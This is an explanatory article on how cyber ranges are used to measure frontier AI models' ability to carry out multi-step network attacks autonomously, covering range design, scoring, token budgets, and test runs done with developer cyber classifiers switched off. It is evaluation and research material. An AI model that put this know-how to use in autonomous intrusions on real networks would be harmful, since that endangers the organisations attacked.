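# Cyber-range evaluations of frontier AI models and how to read their results

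## What a cyber range tests that a single task does not

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or programs can practise attacks without harming anyone. Evaluators use ranges to find out how much of a cyberattack an AI system can carry out by itself. They place the system at a starting point in the network, give it an objective, such as control of a protected server, and record how far it gets. They want to measure autonomy, which is the ability to plan, act and recover from errors over a long task without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, has built several ranges, and university groups and security companies have built others.

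A range takes more work than the older kind of test, a collection of separate security problems that each have a checkable answer. The extra work is worthwhile if a new model can score the same as its predecessor on the separate problems and still be more capable of an autonomous attack.

In 2026, the security company Irregular compared two OpenAI models and found a much larger difference on multi-stage attack scenarios than on single tasks about evading defences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on the evasion tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. On the multi-stage scenarios, they averaged 59% and 27%. The evasion scores alone would not have shown that the newer model was better at long attacks, although scores on Irregular's two other groups of single tasks did rise, from 94% to 100% and from 85% to 100%.

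### The basic terms

A language model takes in and produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It cannot start a program or connect to a machine by itself, so evaluators add software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools (such as a command line), a memory of what it has done, and a loop that returns the result of each action so the model can choose the next one. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt by an agent at one test.

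An agent could keep trying for a very long time, so evaluators usually set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts what the model reads, what it writes and its reasoning towards the budget. The study allowed 50 million tokens per run for each separate security problem and 100 million for the cyber range.

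The separate problems in that study were 71 capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. In a CTF, the designers hide a string of characters, the flag, behind a weakness in a system. An agent that exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it, and a program checks whether it is correct. A set of such self-contained problems is a single-task benchmark. AISI's own set, which it calls "narrow cyber tasks", has 96 problems covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty, from problems that a data analyst with little security knowledge could solve to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience.

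On a range, the agent pursues one objective across several machines. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network, divided into 32 scored steps. The more significant steps have names and are called milestones. Evaluators can report the average number of steps an agent completed, or the completion rate, which is the share of runs that reach the final objective.

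### Five differences

A single task might give the agent a program that prints a hidden string when it receives the right password. The agent has a copy of the program and can study it for as long as its budget lasts. A cyber range might contain a company's research archive that can be opened only from an administrator's workstation. Only a few office computers can reach that workstation, and the agent starts on none of these machines.

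The most obvious difference between a single task and a cyber range is the number of machines. A single task has one isolated program to attack, while the range The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets (sections of a network with limited traffic between them), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Extra machines add work, and they also force the agent to choose between targets, most of which don't help it advance. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built eight ranges with 156 internal machines, 113 of which are decoys that play no part in the attack chain. They found that agents spent many of their actions on machines with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have picked out the promising ones.

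Because the steps in a cyber range depend on each other, failing one can keep an agent from attempting the rest. An agent that fails one CTF can still start the next with the same chance of success. On the company network, an agent that cannot get into an office computer never reaches the workstation, and it scores nothing for the later steps however good it would have been at them. An agent can also complete the hard part of a step and still miss what it needs for the next one. Liu and colleagues describe a failed attempt in which agents managed the technically difficult task of taking control of an internal wiki, but did not search it properly for the login details that opened the next system.

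A range also tests whether the agent can find its own targets. In a CTF, the agent knows which program to look at, and it can infer from the task's existence that the program has a flaw and that somebody has solved the task. On a range, the agent has to find out which machines matter before it can use its skill at breaking into them.

A range also tests how an agent deals with the consequences of its own mistakes. In a single task, an agent that misunderstands the password program can go back to a fresh copy. On a network, it has to continue in an environment that its earlier actions have changed, using its own notes, some of which may be wrong. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the company's multi-stage scenarios, gives as its main criticism of short tasks that they end before errors can accumulate or a bad strategy can reach a dead end. Irregular's late-2025 article *Frontier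 Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* lists what a real intrusion requires beyond technical skill. An agent has to keep to a plan over thousands of interactions, maintain an accurate picture of the network as its memory fills up, and notice when a line of attack has failed. Models at the time were good at individual commands but poor at all of this. Later models have improved a lot, but the list is still a fair description of what a range adds.

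The last difference, length, is smaller than one might expect. The longest of AISI's narrow tasks would take a human expert 12 hours, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and six take eight hours or more. AISI's estimate for The Last Ones is 20 hours. Both figures are uncertain, and AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the narrow tasks, relying on expert estimates for the others. Even so, length alone is unlikely to explain anything ranges measure that CTFs do not.

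### Multi-step and ambiguous

Descriptions of cyber ranges tend to conflate being multi-step with being ambiguous. A task is multi-step when its later stages depend on its earlier ones. It is ambiguous when it states the objective but not the route, so the agent must decide what to try and when to change course. Assembling a wardrobe from a kit takes dozens of dependent steps but involves almost no ambiguity, because the manual gives every step in order. Finding out why a lamp flickers may take only ten minutes, but it is ambiguous because the cause isn't listed in any manual.

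Security tests come in all four combinations.

| | One target | Several machines and dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the route given | A CTF with guiding subtasks | Liu and colleagues' ranges, with the network map and the weaknesses in the prompt |
| Objective only | Irregular's FrontierCyber | AISI's Zero Energy |

An ordinary CTF, which specifies the target but not the method, falls between the two rows on the left. Some benchmarks also offer a guided version that breaks the problem into smaller questions. FrontierCyber is more open-ended than an ordinary CTF. Irregular gives the model a security objective on real, current software or hardware, with no planted weakness and no known solution path. Judging by the cases Irregular describes (a database system, a browser's script engine, a phone), the target is usually a single product, so a test can be highly ambiguous without being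 a range. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, which is evidence about open-ended search more than about crossing a network.

Ranges always require many dependent steps, but their designers choose how much ambiguity to add. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by running agents on the same eight ranges with three different prompts. The first gave only the address of the entry point, the second added a map of the internal network, and the third also gave the weaknesses or the location of useful information. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models in the study, solved 31.7% of the tasks with the first prompt and 46.3% with the third.

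The hints removed much of the ambiguity but left the chain of steps unchanged, so the gain of about 15 percentage points roughly measures how much of the difficulty lay in finding the route. The agent still failed more than half of the tasks when it knew what was wrong with the machines in front of it. Carrying out a long chain therefore seems to have been the larger obstacle for this model. The estimate is rough because each attempt was limited to two hours, and GPT-5.5 already averaged 85 minutes with the bare prompt. Some attempts may have failed because they ran out of time.

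Without an experiment of this kind, it is hard to tell why a model failed on a range. AISI had this problem with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI acknowledged that it could not tell from the record of steps whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

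Irregular makes this distinction in its levels of testing. A task-level test covers one skill. A path-level test covers a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, so it requires planning within a limited space. Only a campaign-level test has several possible paths, with obstacles and uncertainty, so the agent must choose between routes as well as follow one.

The most ambiguous range so far is probably AISI's Zero Energy, made public in December 2026. Most ranges have a planted path, a route to the objective that the designers built in. The agent may not know the path, but somebody has checked that it works. Zero Energy has no planted path, as AISI explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agents received only an objective and had to form hypotheses about the network and devise experiments to test them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack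 AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

Leaving out the planted path makes measurement harder because the designers no longer control how many steps the attack takes. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the model reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines, which made the start easier than AISI had intended. A planted path gives evaluators a known number of steps to score, but a range without one better tests whether an agent can find a route on its own.

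### From chat questions to ranges

AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of models since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how its tests progressed from "chat-based probing" to CTFs and then to multi-step attack simulations. AISI moved to each new kind of test because models had improved and the existing tests had become too easy.

A model's knowledge of security, which conversation can reveal, proved a poor guide to its performance. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, an October 2025 collection of knowledge questions, CTFs and range exercises, reports that the leading models levelled off at about 70% on security knowledge but managed only 20% to 40% in multi-step contests against an opponent.

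CTFs required models to act, and for a while they were hard enough. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models succeeded at under 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task. Irregular reports that the best scores on Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 CTF tasks from 2024, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular also cautions that the problems in public benchmarks like Cybench circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training.

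By the spring of 2026, AISI's private tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the newest models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. When AISI lifted that limit, success rates rose so high that it could no longer calculate how long a task the newest models could handle. Evaluators call a test saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it cannot distinguish between models. A flat score on a saturated test is little evidence of whether models have improved, because a model that already solves every task cannot score higher.

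AISI built The Last Ones as a first step beyond tests of isolated skills. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and AISI concluded that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. It then began building harder ranges, of which Zero Energy is the hardest to date. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Because both Astra models have the same completion rate, they can be compared on this range only by the effort they needed. Help Net Security reports a median of 42.6 hours per run for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

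## Choosing or building a range

AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The builder of a range has to decide how large it is, where the agent starts, whether a route to the objective exists, how much the prompt reveals, which defences run, and whether outsiders may see the finished network. Each choice affects what a success or failure on the range can mean.

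An evaluator can also use a ready-made range, but AISI found few that suited AI agents. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's own work, Ghanem (2025) explained that ranges for training security staff often demonstrate a single weakness and leave the trainee in little doubt about what to try. Others suit the AI systems of the early 2020s, which had different shortcomings from language models. Ghanem suspected that good ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. The market has since grown. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from SpecterOps, the US security company that helped build AISI's ranges, lists dozens of ready-made scenarios.

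The main designs differ as follows.

| Design | Builder | Size | Route to the objective | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | AISI | 32 steps, about 20 machines | Planted | None |
| Cooling Tower | AISI | 7 steps | Planted | None |
| Zero Energy | AISI | A small company network with three identity domains | Not planted | Automatic protection on the machines, no defenders |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | 10 scenarios | Several branches, mapped beforehand | Monitoring that responds, simulated staff |
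| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 226 challenges, mostly on single products | Not planted | The products' own protections |
| AgentCyberRange | Liu and colleagues | 8 ranges of 15 to 23 machines | Planted | Antivirus, honeypots or a simulated defender on some ranges |

### Size and layout

The division of The Last Ones into four subnets matters at least as much as its number of machines. In a typical CTF, Ghanem said, the targets are at most a handful of containers (lightweight software packages that share one computer's operating system). Every container can reach every other, so the agent can see the whole problem with a single scan. When designers put firewalls between parts of a network, the agent has to work out what it can reach from each machine, and it may have to return to an early machine with something it learned later. CTFs rarely include this exploration because human players find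 it dull, but Ghanem thought it was probably one of the bottlenecks most worth measuring in models.

The number of machines or steps in a range can be a misleading guide to its difficulty. In AgentCyberRange, the open set of ranges that Liu and colleagues built at Fudan University, only three to six machines on each range belong to the attack chain, and the rest are decoys. Designers also decide for themselves what counts as a step. Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical machinery), has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), but Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step Last Ones first.

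Designers also have to choose what to build the machines from. AISI decided against containers because they make it hard to include Windows or realistic network monitoring. It instead uses virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers with their own operating systems, nested inside larger servers. Irregular says it uses containers with realistic operating systems and security controls for CyScenarioBench. AISI's method gives more control over the network, but it can also make a range less realistic. Help Net Security reports that on Zero Energy, AISI had to switch off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly inside nested virtual machines. The range therefore lacked a defence that a real company might have had, even though AISI had chosen virtual machines for realism.

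A program can generate ranges quickly by combining weaknesses from a stock list. Ghanem objected that such ranges lack a coherent story. On a real network, a document on one machine may describe how a distant part of the network works, and an attacker can use that information much later. Such clues are hard to include unless someone designs the network as a whole.

### Where the agent starts

In AISI's early ranges, the agent starts with access to the network and has to expand it. Ghanem said this was because attackers have many ways to get that first access, and AISI was more interested in what they could do with it. Starting inside the network also means that every run produces some evidence about movement between machines. If agents had to break in first, many runs might end before they got inside.

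A range that starts the agent at an entry point gives no evidence about whether it could have broken in. Liu and colleagues therefore built two sets of tests. One has 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications, of the kind companies expose to the internet, and measures whether an agent can get in. The other consists of ranges, which measure what the agent can do from an entry point. The percentage of web tasks that GPT-5.5 solved was about half the percentage of range tasks it solved. The two percentages count different things, but they suggest that in a combined test, many runs would have ended before the agent reached the internal network.

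AISI meant Zero Energy to include more of the attacker's approach to the network. The agents started on a machine that could send traffic to the company's network but had no login for it. However, the router error described earlier let them bypass the outward-facing machines. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to test an outside start and an inside start separately in the next version. This would let AISI distinguish a model that cannot get in from one that gets in and then stalls.

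### Planted paths and open targets

The designers of The Last Ones planted a chain of weaknesses that leads to a protected internal database, so they knew a solution before any model tried the range. The objective is to extract sensitive data from that database. They grouped the 32 steps into nine milestones, as McFadyen and colleagues describe, so an agent that fails to reach the database still gets a score for how far it came. SpecterOps says its scenarios have "known completion paths" and reproduce attacks its staff have carried out on clients' real networks. If that is right, a planted path can still be realistic.

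A planted path gives evaluators a known number of steps to score. They also know that a solution exists, because somebody has checked that the path works. If every model fails, the reason is therefore the models themselves or the time and tools they had.

The disadvantage is that someone planted the weaknesses the agent is looking for. All of them are designed to be exploitable, and those on the attack chain are designed to lead to the next step. On a company's real network, nobody has arranged for flaws to connect, and an attacker may spend days on one that leads nowhere. *From Controlled to the Wild* makes a similar criticism of most tests of AI agents for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). These tests reward predefined goals, such as recovering a flag or reproducing a known exploit, which measures bounded skills but not open-ended exploration or strategic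 choice. The paper proposes counting validated vulnerabilities instead of completed tasks.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench keeps the planned route but adds alternatives. Irregular studies a real incident, works out which decisions the attackers made and under what constraints, and turns these into an attack tree. An attack tree maps the possible routes to an objective and the conditions an attacker must meet at each point. To open a protected archive, for example, an attacker might steal an administrator's password or take over the server that holds the backups. Irregular then builds a new network around the tree.

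The tree helps to explain failures because it maps the branches, which lets Irregular record a wrong choice separately from a failed step. Irregular also records when an agent loses track of the situation or assumes a change in the network that could not have happened. The company acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long run are still coarse, and that full campaigns with several possible paths are complicated to design.

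Zero Energy has no map of this kind. Its network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a separately managed collection of those accounts and permissions, so an agent that controls one forest does not automatically control the next. The company uses single sign-on, has a dedicated workstation for its administrators, and signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The agent's objective is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain.

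The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design and found no complete route to that objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The Spanish-language outlet took this claim from another publication's summary. If the claim is accurate, nobody knew before the test whether Zero Energy could be solved.

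This uncertainty makes failures harder to interpret than successes. A success shows that the agent found its own route, but a failure could mean either that the agent was too weak or that the network was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have been nearly uninterpretable if the two Astra models had also failed. Their success showed that a route existed, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures evidence about its ability. A planted path avoids this problem, so it remains the better design for weaker models, which will fail often.

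Irregular's *FrontierCyber* also lets the agent choose its route to the objective, but it tries to keep everything else fixed. Each challenge has an environment, which is the real product under attack; an objective, such as reading a protected file; and a configuration, which sets the agent's initial access, tools, information and budget. Every model starts with the same configuration and objective, and proves success by retrieving a hidden value that becomes readable only when the agent succeeds. Some challenges use an older version of a product with a publicly known flaw, and Irregular marks these separately because they test exploitation rather than discovery.

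Partial progress is harder to recognise when nobody knows the steps, so Irregular plants signs of progress instead of weaknesses. On one phone, it installed an app with a distinctive name. A web browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning while the model is working through the browser, it has probably got past a protection, even if it never reaches the objective.

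### What the prompt reveals

If the prompt identifies the machines that matter, it can undo much of the designers' work, because the model no longer has to search through the decoys. On the ranges, GPT-5.5 left most tasks unsolved even with hints, but web tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty on web applications was in reaching the right page. When the prompt named the pages that contained weaknesses, success rose by as much as 21.8 percentage points. Without that help, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the weaknesses two interactions away from the starting page and 11% of those six away.

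A prompt that gives only the objective, like the one for Zero Energy, puts the model closest to an attacker's position, while a prompt with hints is better for diagnosing a failure. An evaluator can use both on the same range, but each version of the prompt requires its own set of runs. If only a few long runs are possible, the objective-only version is usually the better choice, because hints make the score hard to interpret as a measure of autonomy.

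### Defences

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. This made the ranges simpler to build and run, but it kept AISI from observing whether agents could avoid detection, which Ghanem said in 2025 was probably the first skill he would want to check. AISI consulted the NCSC on the harder ranges that followed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy runs endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks suspicious programs on individual machines, but it still has no security team to respond to what the software detects.

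Liu and colleagues included more kinds of defence, though only on some of their ranges. Antivirus software blocks common attack tools, so the agent has to adapt them. Honeypots are decoy services that alert the defenders when touched, so careless exploration can expose the agent. Some machines restart at intervals, cutting off any agent that has not prepared a way back in. On selected ranges, a second AI agent plays the defender and reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins. The agents under test often got past the antivirus software but kept setting off the honeypots, a weakness that an undefended range would not have revealed.

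CyScenarioBench adds simulated employees who vary in how alert they are to security threats and respond to attempts to deceive them as Irregular believes real staff would. Irregular can therefore test persuasion as part of an attack, which AISI's ranges don't allow. The result depends on how closely the simulated staff resemble real people.

Human defenders would be more realistic. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because simpler settings are now too easy for agents. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. This makes it hard to compare models. If two models face different teams, the difference in their scores may come from the teams. An automated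 defender behaves more consistently, but how well it defends depends on its design.

### Private or public

Ghanem observed that players of public CTFs often publish write-ups of how they won, so a model may succeed partly by reasoning and partly by recalling a solution. Irregular calls this known-solution contamination. It is hard to detect from a single score because remembered and discovered solutions can produce the same flag. One warning sign is that a model does well on published tasks but much worse on new ones that experts consider equally hard. Another is that an agent goes straight to the right weakness without exploring anything else.

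Irregular therefore keeps CyScenarioBench private and builds each scenario from scratch. But privacy prevents outsiders from repeating the test or checking the network for mistakes. Liu and colleagues instead published their ranges, along with the software that runs them and checks the results, so anyone can now test a new model on the same eight networks. These tests will be most useful in the first months, before write-ups accumulate and later models have had a chance to train on them.

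Challenges built on real products go out of date even if the test stays private. When a model discovers a flaw in a current database, Irregular reports it to the developers. Once they fix and disclose it, the challenge no longer tests discovery. Irregular therefore takes snapshots, which are dated versions of the whole suite with the exact products, objectives and scoring rules. It warns that even on the same snapshot, a run in June is not comparable with one in September, because information published in between may have made the challenges easier. Evaluators who want to compare a new model with an old one therefore have to run the old one again.

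### Estimating difficulty before anyone has solved the range

Designers have a good idea of how hard a weakness is to exploit if they planted it, but they have to guess the difficulty of a range with no planted path. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did. The forecast may have been wrong partly because the router gave those models an easier start, but AISI's chief executive also said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

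Before any model attempts a FrontierCyber challenge, Irregular predicts how hard it will be and places it in one of four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. Irregular considers the programming language, how closely security researchers have already examined the product, how often people have found flaws in it, how many weaknesses an attacker would probably have to combine, and how strong the protections are. For a phone, Irregular starts from the score of the most similar software and multiplies it to account for the entry point, the objective and the device's settings. After the runs, experts examine what the models did and compare it with the prediction.

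The results so far only partly support the difficulty bands. If the bands were accurate, success rates should fall from Easy to Hard. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. As predicted, the Elite challenges were the hardest for both models, and the Easy ones were the easiest for GPT-6 Astra. But both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates barely differed across the first three bands. Chance may explain the reversal if the bands contain few challenges. Irregular advises against relying on the predicted score of any single challenge and judges capability from the pattern across the suite.

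Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a separate method for scoring the difficulty of scenarios with known steps. Scores normally run from 0 to 10. A scenario below 4 is within reach of a newcomer to security research, one from 4 to 6.9 needs an experienced researcher, one from 7 to 8.9 needs an expert, and anything higher needs one of the best in the field.

The scorers divide the scenario into steps and rate each step on five capabilities: finding weaknesses, writing exploits, gathering information, staying hidden and deceiving people. Each capability has several parts, and written guidelines describe what each number means. In the guidelines for the breadth of a search, for instance, a step scores 0 if the prompt gives the exact target and 10 if the target is hardened and actively works against reconnaissance. A formula then combines the five capability scores, c₁ to c₅:

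step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Here e is the constant 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponential. The formula converts the scores into amounts of difficulty, with each extra point nearly tripling the amount, then adds them and converts the total back to the scale. The hardest capability therefore largely determines the result. The subtraction cancels the contribution of capabilities that scored 0. If a step scores 3.0 for writing an exploit, 1.9 for staying hidden and 0 for the rest, the sum in the brackets is 20.1 + 6.7 + 3 − 4, or 25.8, and the step score is 3.2.

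A similar formula combines the step scores into one score for the scenario. Irregular then rates planning and coordination, divides that sixth rating by five, and adds the result, which is at most two points. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario based on the methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scores 3.4. The planning rating of 4.2 adds 0.84 to the combined step score, for a total of 5.4. A newcomer could do any single step, but the whole scenario calls for an experienced researcher.

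SOLVE+ measures difficulty for people, and it may be a poor guide for models because of how its formula combines steps. Ten steps that each score 3.0 combine to about 5.3 before planning is added, and a hundred combine to about 7.6. An agent that completes each step 95% of the time and cannot retry would finish ten steps in about 60% of runs and a hundred steps in fewer than 1%. Real agents can often retry, so the fall would be less steep, but a long chain of easy steps could still be much harder for an unreliable agent than the score implies. Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective and has colleagues review the scores before it uses a new scenario. The division by five is also only its current best estimate. SOLVE+ is most useful for showing which step of a scenario is hard and why. The total is less informative because very different scenarios can have the same total.

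### Faults in the design

Even a carefully planned chain can have a shortcut, a route to the objective that the designers overlooked. If the agent takes it, the score suggests skills that the agent never had to use. Shortcuts are often visible in the record of a run, where the agent reaches a late milestone without having passed the earlier ones. They are hard to rule out in advance. Irregular notes that installing one default application, or changing one setting, can create a path or remove one. According to Diario TI, AISI missed the router error in Zero Energy during its own review.

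An unexpected route may also be a real achievement, so evaluators have to decide whether to give credit for it. In Liu and colleagues' web tests, agents found working attacks that were not on the designers' list, including a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a program for generating images. The checking software gives credit only for attacks on the list, which keeps the scores comparable but ignores some of the most impressive work. On the ranges, the software looks for marker files on each machine, which show that the agent got there but not how.

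Cooling Tower had a different fault. AISI built it to test attacks on industrial control systems, but its early steps involve ordinary office computing. When Mythos Preview first failed to complete the range, it was stuck in those steps. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, since the model had hardly had a chance to try one. Runs that keep ending at the same early step usually indicate such a bottleneck. Designers can get around it by starting some runs after the difficult step or by giving a hint there. Either way, they must give the agent whatever it would have learned on the way, such as login details or a map of the network.

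Errors in estimates of human time are the hardest fault to notice, because no one can detect them from a model's runs. AISI estimates 20 hours for The Last Ones. If the true figure were 40, no model's score would change, but completing the range would represent twice as much expert work. For public CTFs, competitions record how long the first team took to solve each problem. Timing people on a range is much more expensive if each attempt takes several working days. Designers who estimate instead already know the route, so they may underestimate how long a newcomer would take to find it.

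## Running the attempts

Once the range is built, evaluators have to decide which version of the model to test, which software and tools to give it, how many tokens and hours it may use, and how many runs to do. They also decide whether the model can reach the internet and whether the developer's safeguards are on. Any of these choices can change the score. Evaluators need to settle them before the first run, because a change halfway through makes the earlier runs hard to compare with the later ones.

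### The model, its tools and its time

A model's name can fail to identify which version an evaluator tested. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which are versions saved at different stages of its development. The earlier one finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and never finished Cooling Tower. The newer one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to say how much better the newer checkpoint was, but someone who read only the earlier results would have thought that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower.

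The agent's tools matter because an agent without a working tool has to build one or give up. On Zero Energy, the agents started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security software. Tools can also break without anyone noticing, since the score records only that the agent failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed the records of 6,390 test runs and found both tool faults and model refusals.

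Evaluators also choose whether to tell the agent that an answer is wrong and let it try again. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, agents learned when they had completed the task but got no hints about partial progress. The researchers measured the effect of repeated attempts only on their five benchmarks outside security, where retrying raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points. Feedback on whether an attempt worked is fairly realistic on a range, because an attacker can usually tell whether a stolen password works.

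A time limit can hide an ability completely. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget, so no model would have finished under a two-hour limit like the one on AgentCyberRange. Time limits also penalise a model whose developer's servers are slow. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this by repeating any run in which a single response took more than 90 minutes.

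The number of runs affects how reliable the average is, and it should be the same at every token budget. On The Last Ones, AISI gave the strongest models it tested 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. Some older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and only 5 of up to 100 million. Their averages beyond 10 million tokens come from fewer runs and can shift at that point simply because the group of runs has changed.

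Evaluators also need a rule for runs cut short by technical faults. Mathur reports that an infrastructure problem ended one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy early. AISI counted 11 successes in 11 completed runs. Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the agent. The decision is more convincing if evaluators write the rule beforehand, when they cannot know which model it will favour.

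### Safeguards on or off

Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block misuse. AISI usually tests with the cyber classifiers off, by arrangement with the developers. If the classifiers were on, a blocked request would lower the score just as a failed attack does, so the result would partly measure the classifiers.

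A score with safeguards off estimates what the model can do, while a score with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary customer could get it to do. The Zero Energy results come from runs with safeguards off. The distinction matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can often undo its refusal training.

Switching off the classifiers doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model, so some failures may still be refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mostly those involving reverse engineering. AISI repeated those tasks a few times, and the model then made proper attempts. A refusal could lower the score more on a range, since an agent that declines an early step gets no credit for the later ones.

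### Why runs need so many tokens

Most of a 100-million-token budget goes to text the model has already processed. Each time the model chooses an action, the scaffold sends it the history of the run, and all of that text counts towards the budget again. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens would use up 100 million tokens in about a thousand actions.

Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long runs also need compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of its history and continues from the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction in their main experiments whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Without compaction, a run could end because the history was full, with most of the budget unused. However, the summary may omit a detail from an early machine that the agent needs twenty steps later.

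Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 78 CTFs and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. It compares the time each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. This trend means that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, though there was a lot of variation around it. On The Last Ones, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, no model AISI tested reached the final objective with fewer than 30 million tokens.

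### Small and large budgets

AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it tracks performance on narrow tasks over time, and up to 100 million on ranges. It keeps the smaller limit constant so that it can compare new models with old ones, but acknowledges that this limit understates what recent models can do.

The understatement is considerable. AISI summarises performance on the narrow tasks as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in expert time, at which it expects a model to succeed 80% of the time. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. The estimated trend in time horizons across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

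Larger token budgets raise success rates, but the gain per token shrinks as the budget grows. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports tests AISI ran with Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens and the last takes about 25 million, for the same gain. Still, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have shown no model solving them.

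Scores on ranges were mostly still rising at 100 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI reported this of the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and expected further gains from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues later measured the rise at the limit for five models on The Last Ones, using this formula:

rate of growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if growth continued at the same pace. The researchers counted a model as levelling off if this number was below 1. Three of the five models' scores were still rising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off at a high score, and its runs that had already reached the objective had no steps left to complete.

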